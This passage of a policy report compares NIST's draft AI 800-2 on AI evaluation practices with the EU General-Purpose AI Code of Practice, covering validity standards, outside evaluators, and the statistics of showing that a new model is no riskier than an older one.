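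The draft and the agreement both come from CAISI and are meant to carry out the same instruction. CAISI's staff will probably use the draft when they help GSA choose benchmarks, which Practice 1.2 covers. Better evidence that the draft is being used would be a GSA checklist that cites it, or a federal contract that requires a vendor to follow some of its practices.

### The EU code of practice

According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code was published on 10 July 2025, more than six months before NIST released the draft, so it can't have used the published draft. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by following the code, whereas following AI 800-2 has no such legal effect. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another company,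 xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter contains the rules on testing, and applies only to the most advanced models. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories promise evaluations with three qualities:

| Quality | Meaning in the code | Closest practices in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are accurate within the test setting, with enough items, no test data in training and close inspection of outputs | 2.4 and 3.1 |
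| External validity | Results are a suitable guide to the model's behavior outside the test | 1.2 and 2.1 |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | 2.2 and 3.2 |

These are general standards of good measurement, so two groups of experts could easily arrive at them separately. The code is more demanding on some points. It requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, strong enough to match what a relevant attacker could do, while the draft has evaluators weigh elicitation against cost and comparability. The code also considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Its signatories must use qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar in risk to one already judged safe.

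Many automated benchmarks don't have to meet the three standards, because the standards don't cover "lighter-touch" evaluations. Signatories must run these at intervals throughout a model's life, and the code gives automated evaluations as an example. The full rules apply to the more thorough assessment a company must carry out before it puts a model on the market.

Benchmarks matter more when a company wants to show that a new model is no riskier than an older one. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and meets the other conditions.

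An evaluator could easily misapply this condition by treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". Suppose the benchmark has about 200 items and the difference between the two models' scores has a standard error of 2.2 points, as it did for the rail assistants. The new model would have to score about 3.6 points lower than the old one before the company could be 95% confident that it was no more capable on such items. The code calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify a confidence level. The draft's advice on uncertainty would help here.

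The Network's guide is the only documented connection between the two texts. It cites the draft throughout and mentions the code's three standards in a footnote about validity. An outside evaluator working for a signatory might therefore learn of the draft through the Network. But the Network doesn't claim that following its guide or NIST's draft would satisfy the code.

NIST's notices for two later drafts use wording similar to its notice for AI 800-2, but this doesn't show that either draft uses the methods in AI 800-2. In its August notice on AI 200-2, the framework for customized tests, NIST invites comments from evaluators, business decision-makers and procurement specialists in almost the same words it used for AI 800-2, but does not mention the earlier draft. The title of NIST's November notice on uplift studies begins "Towards Best Practices for", as did the title of its January notice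 on AI 800-2.
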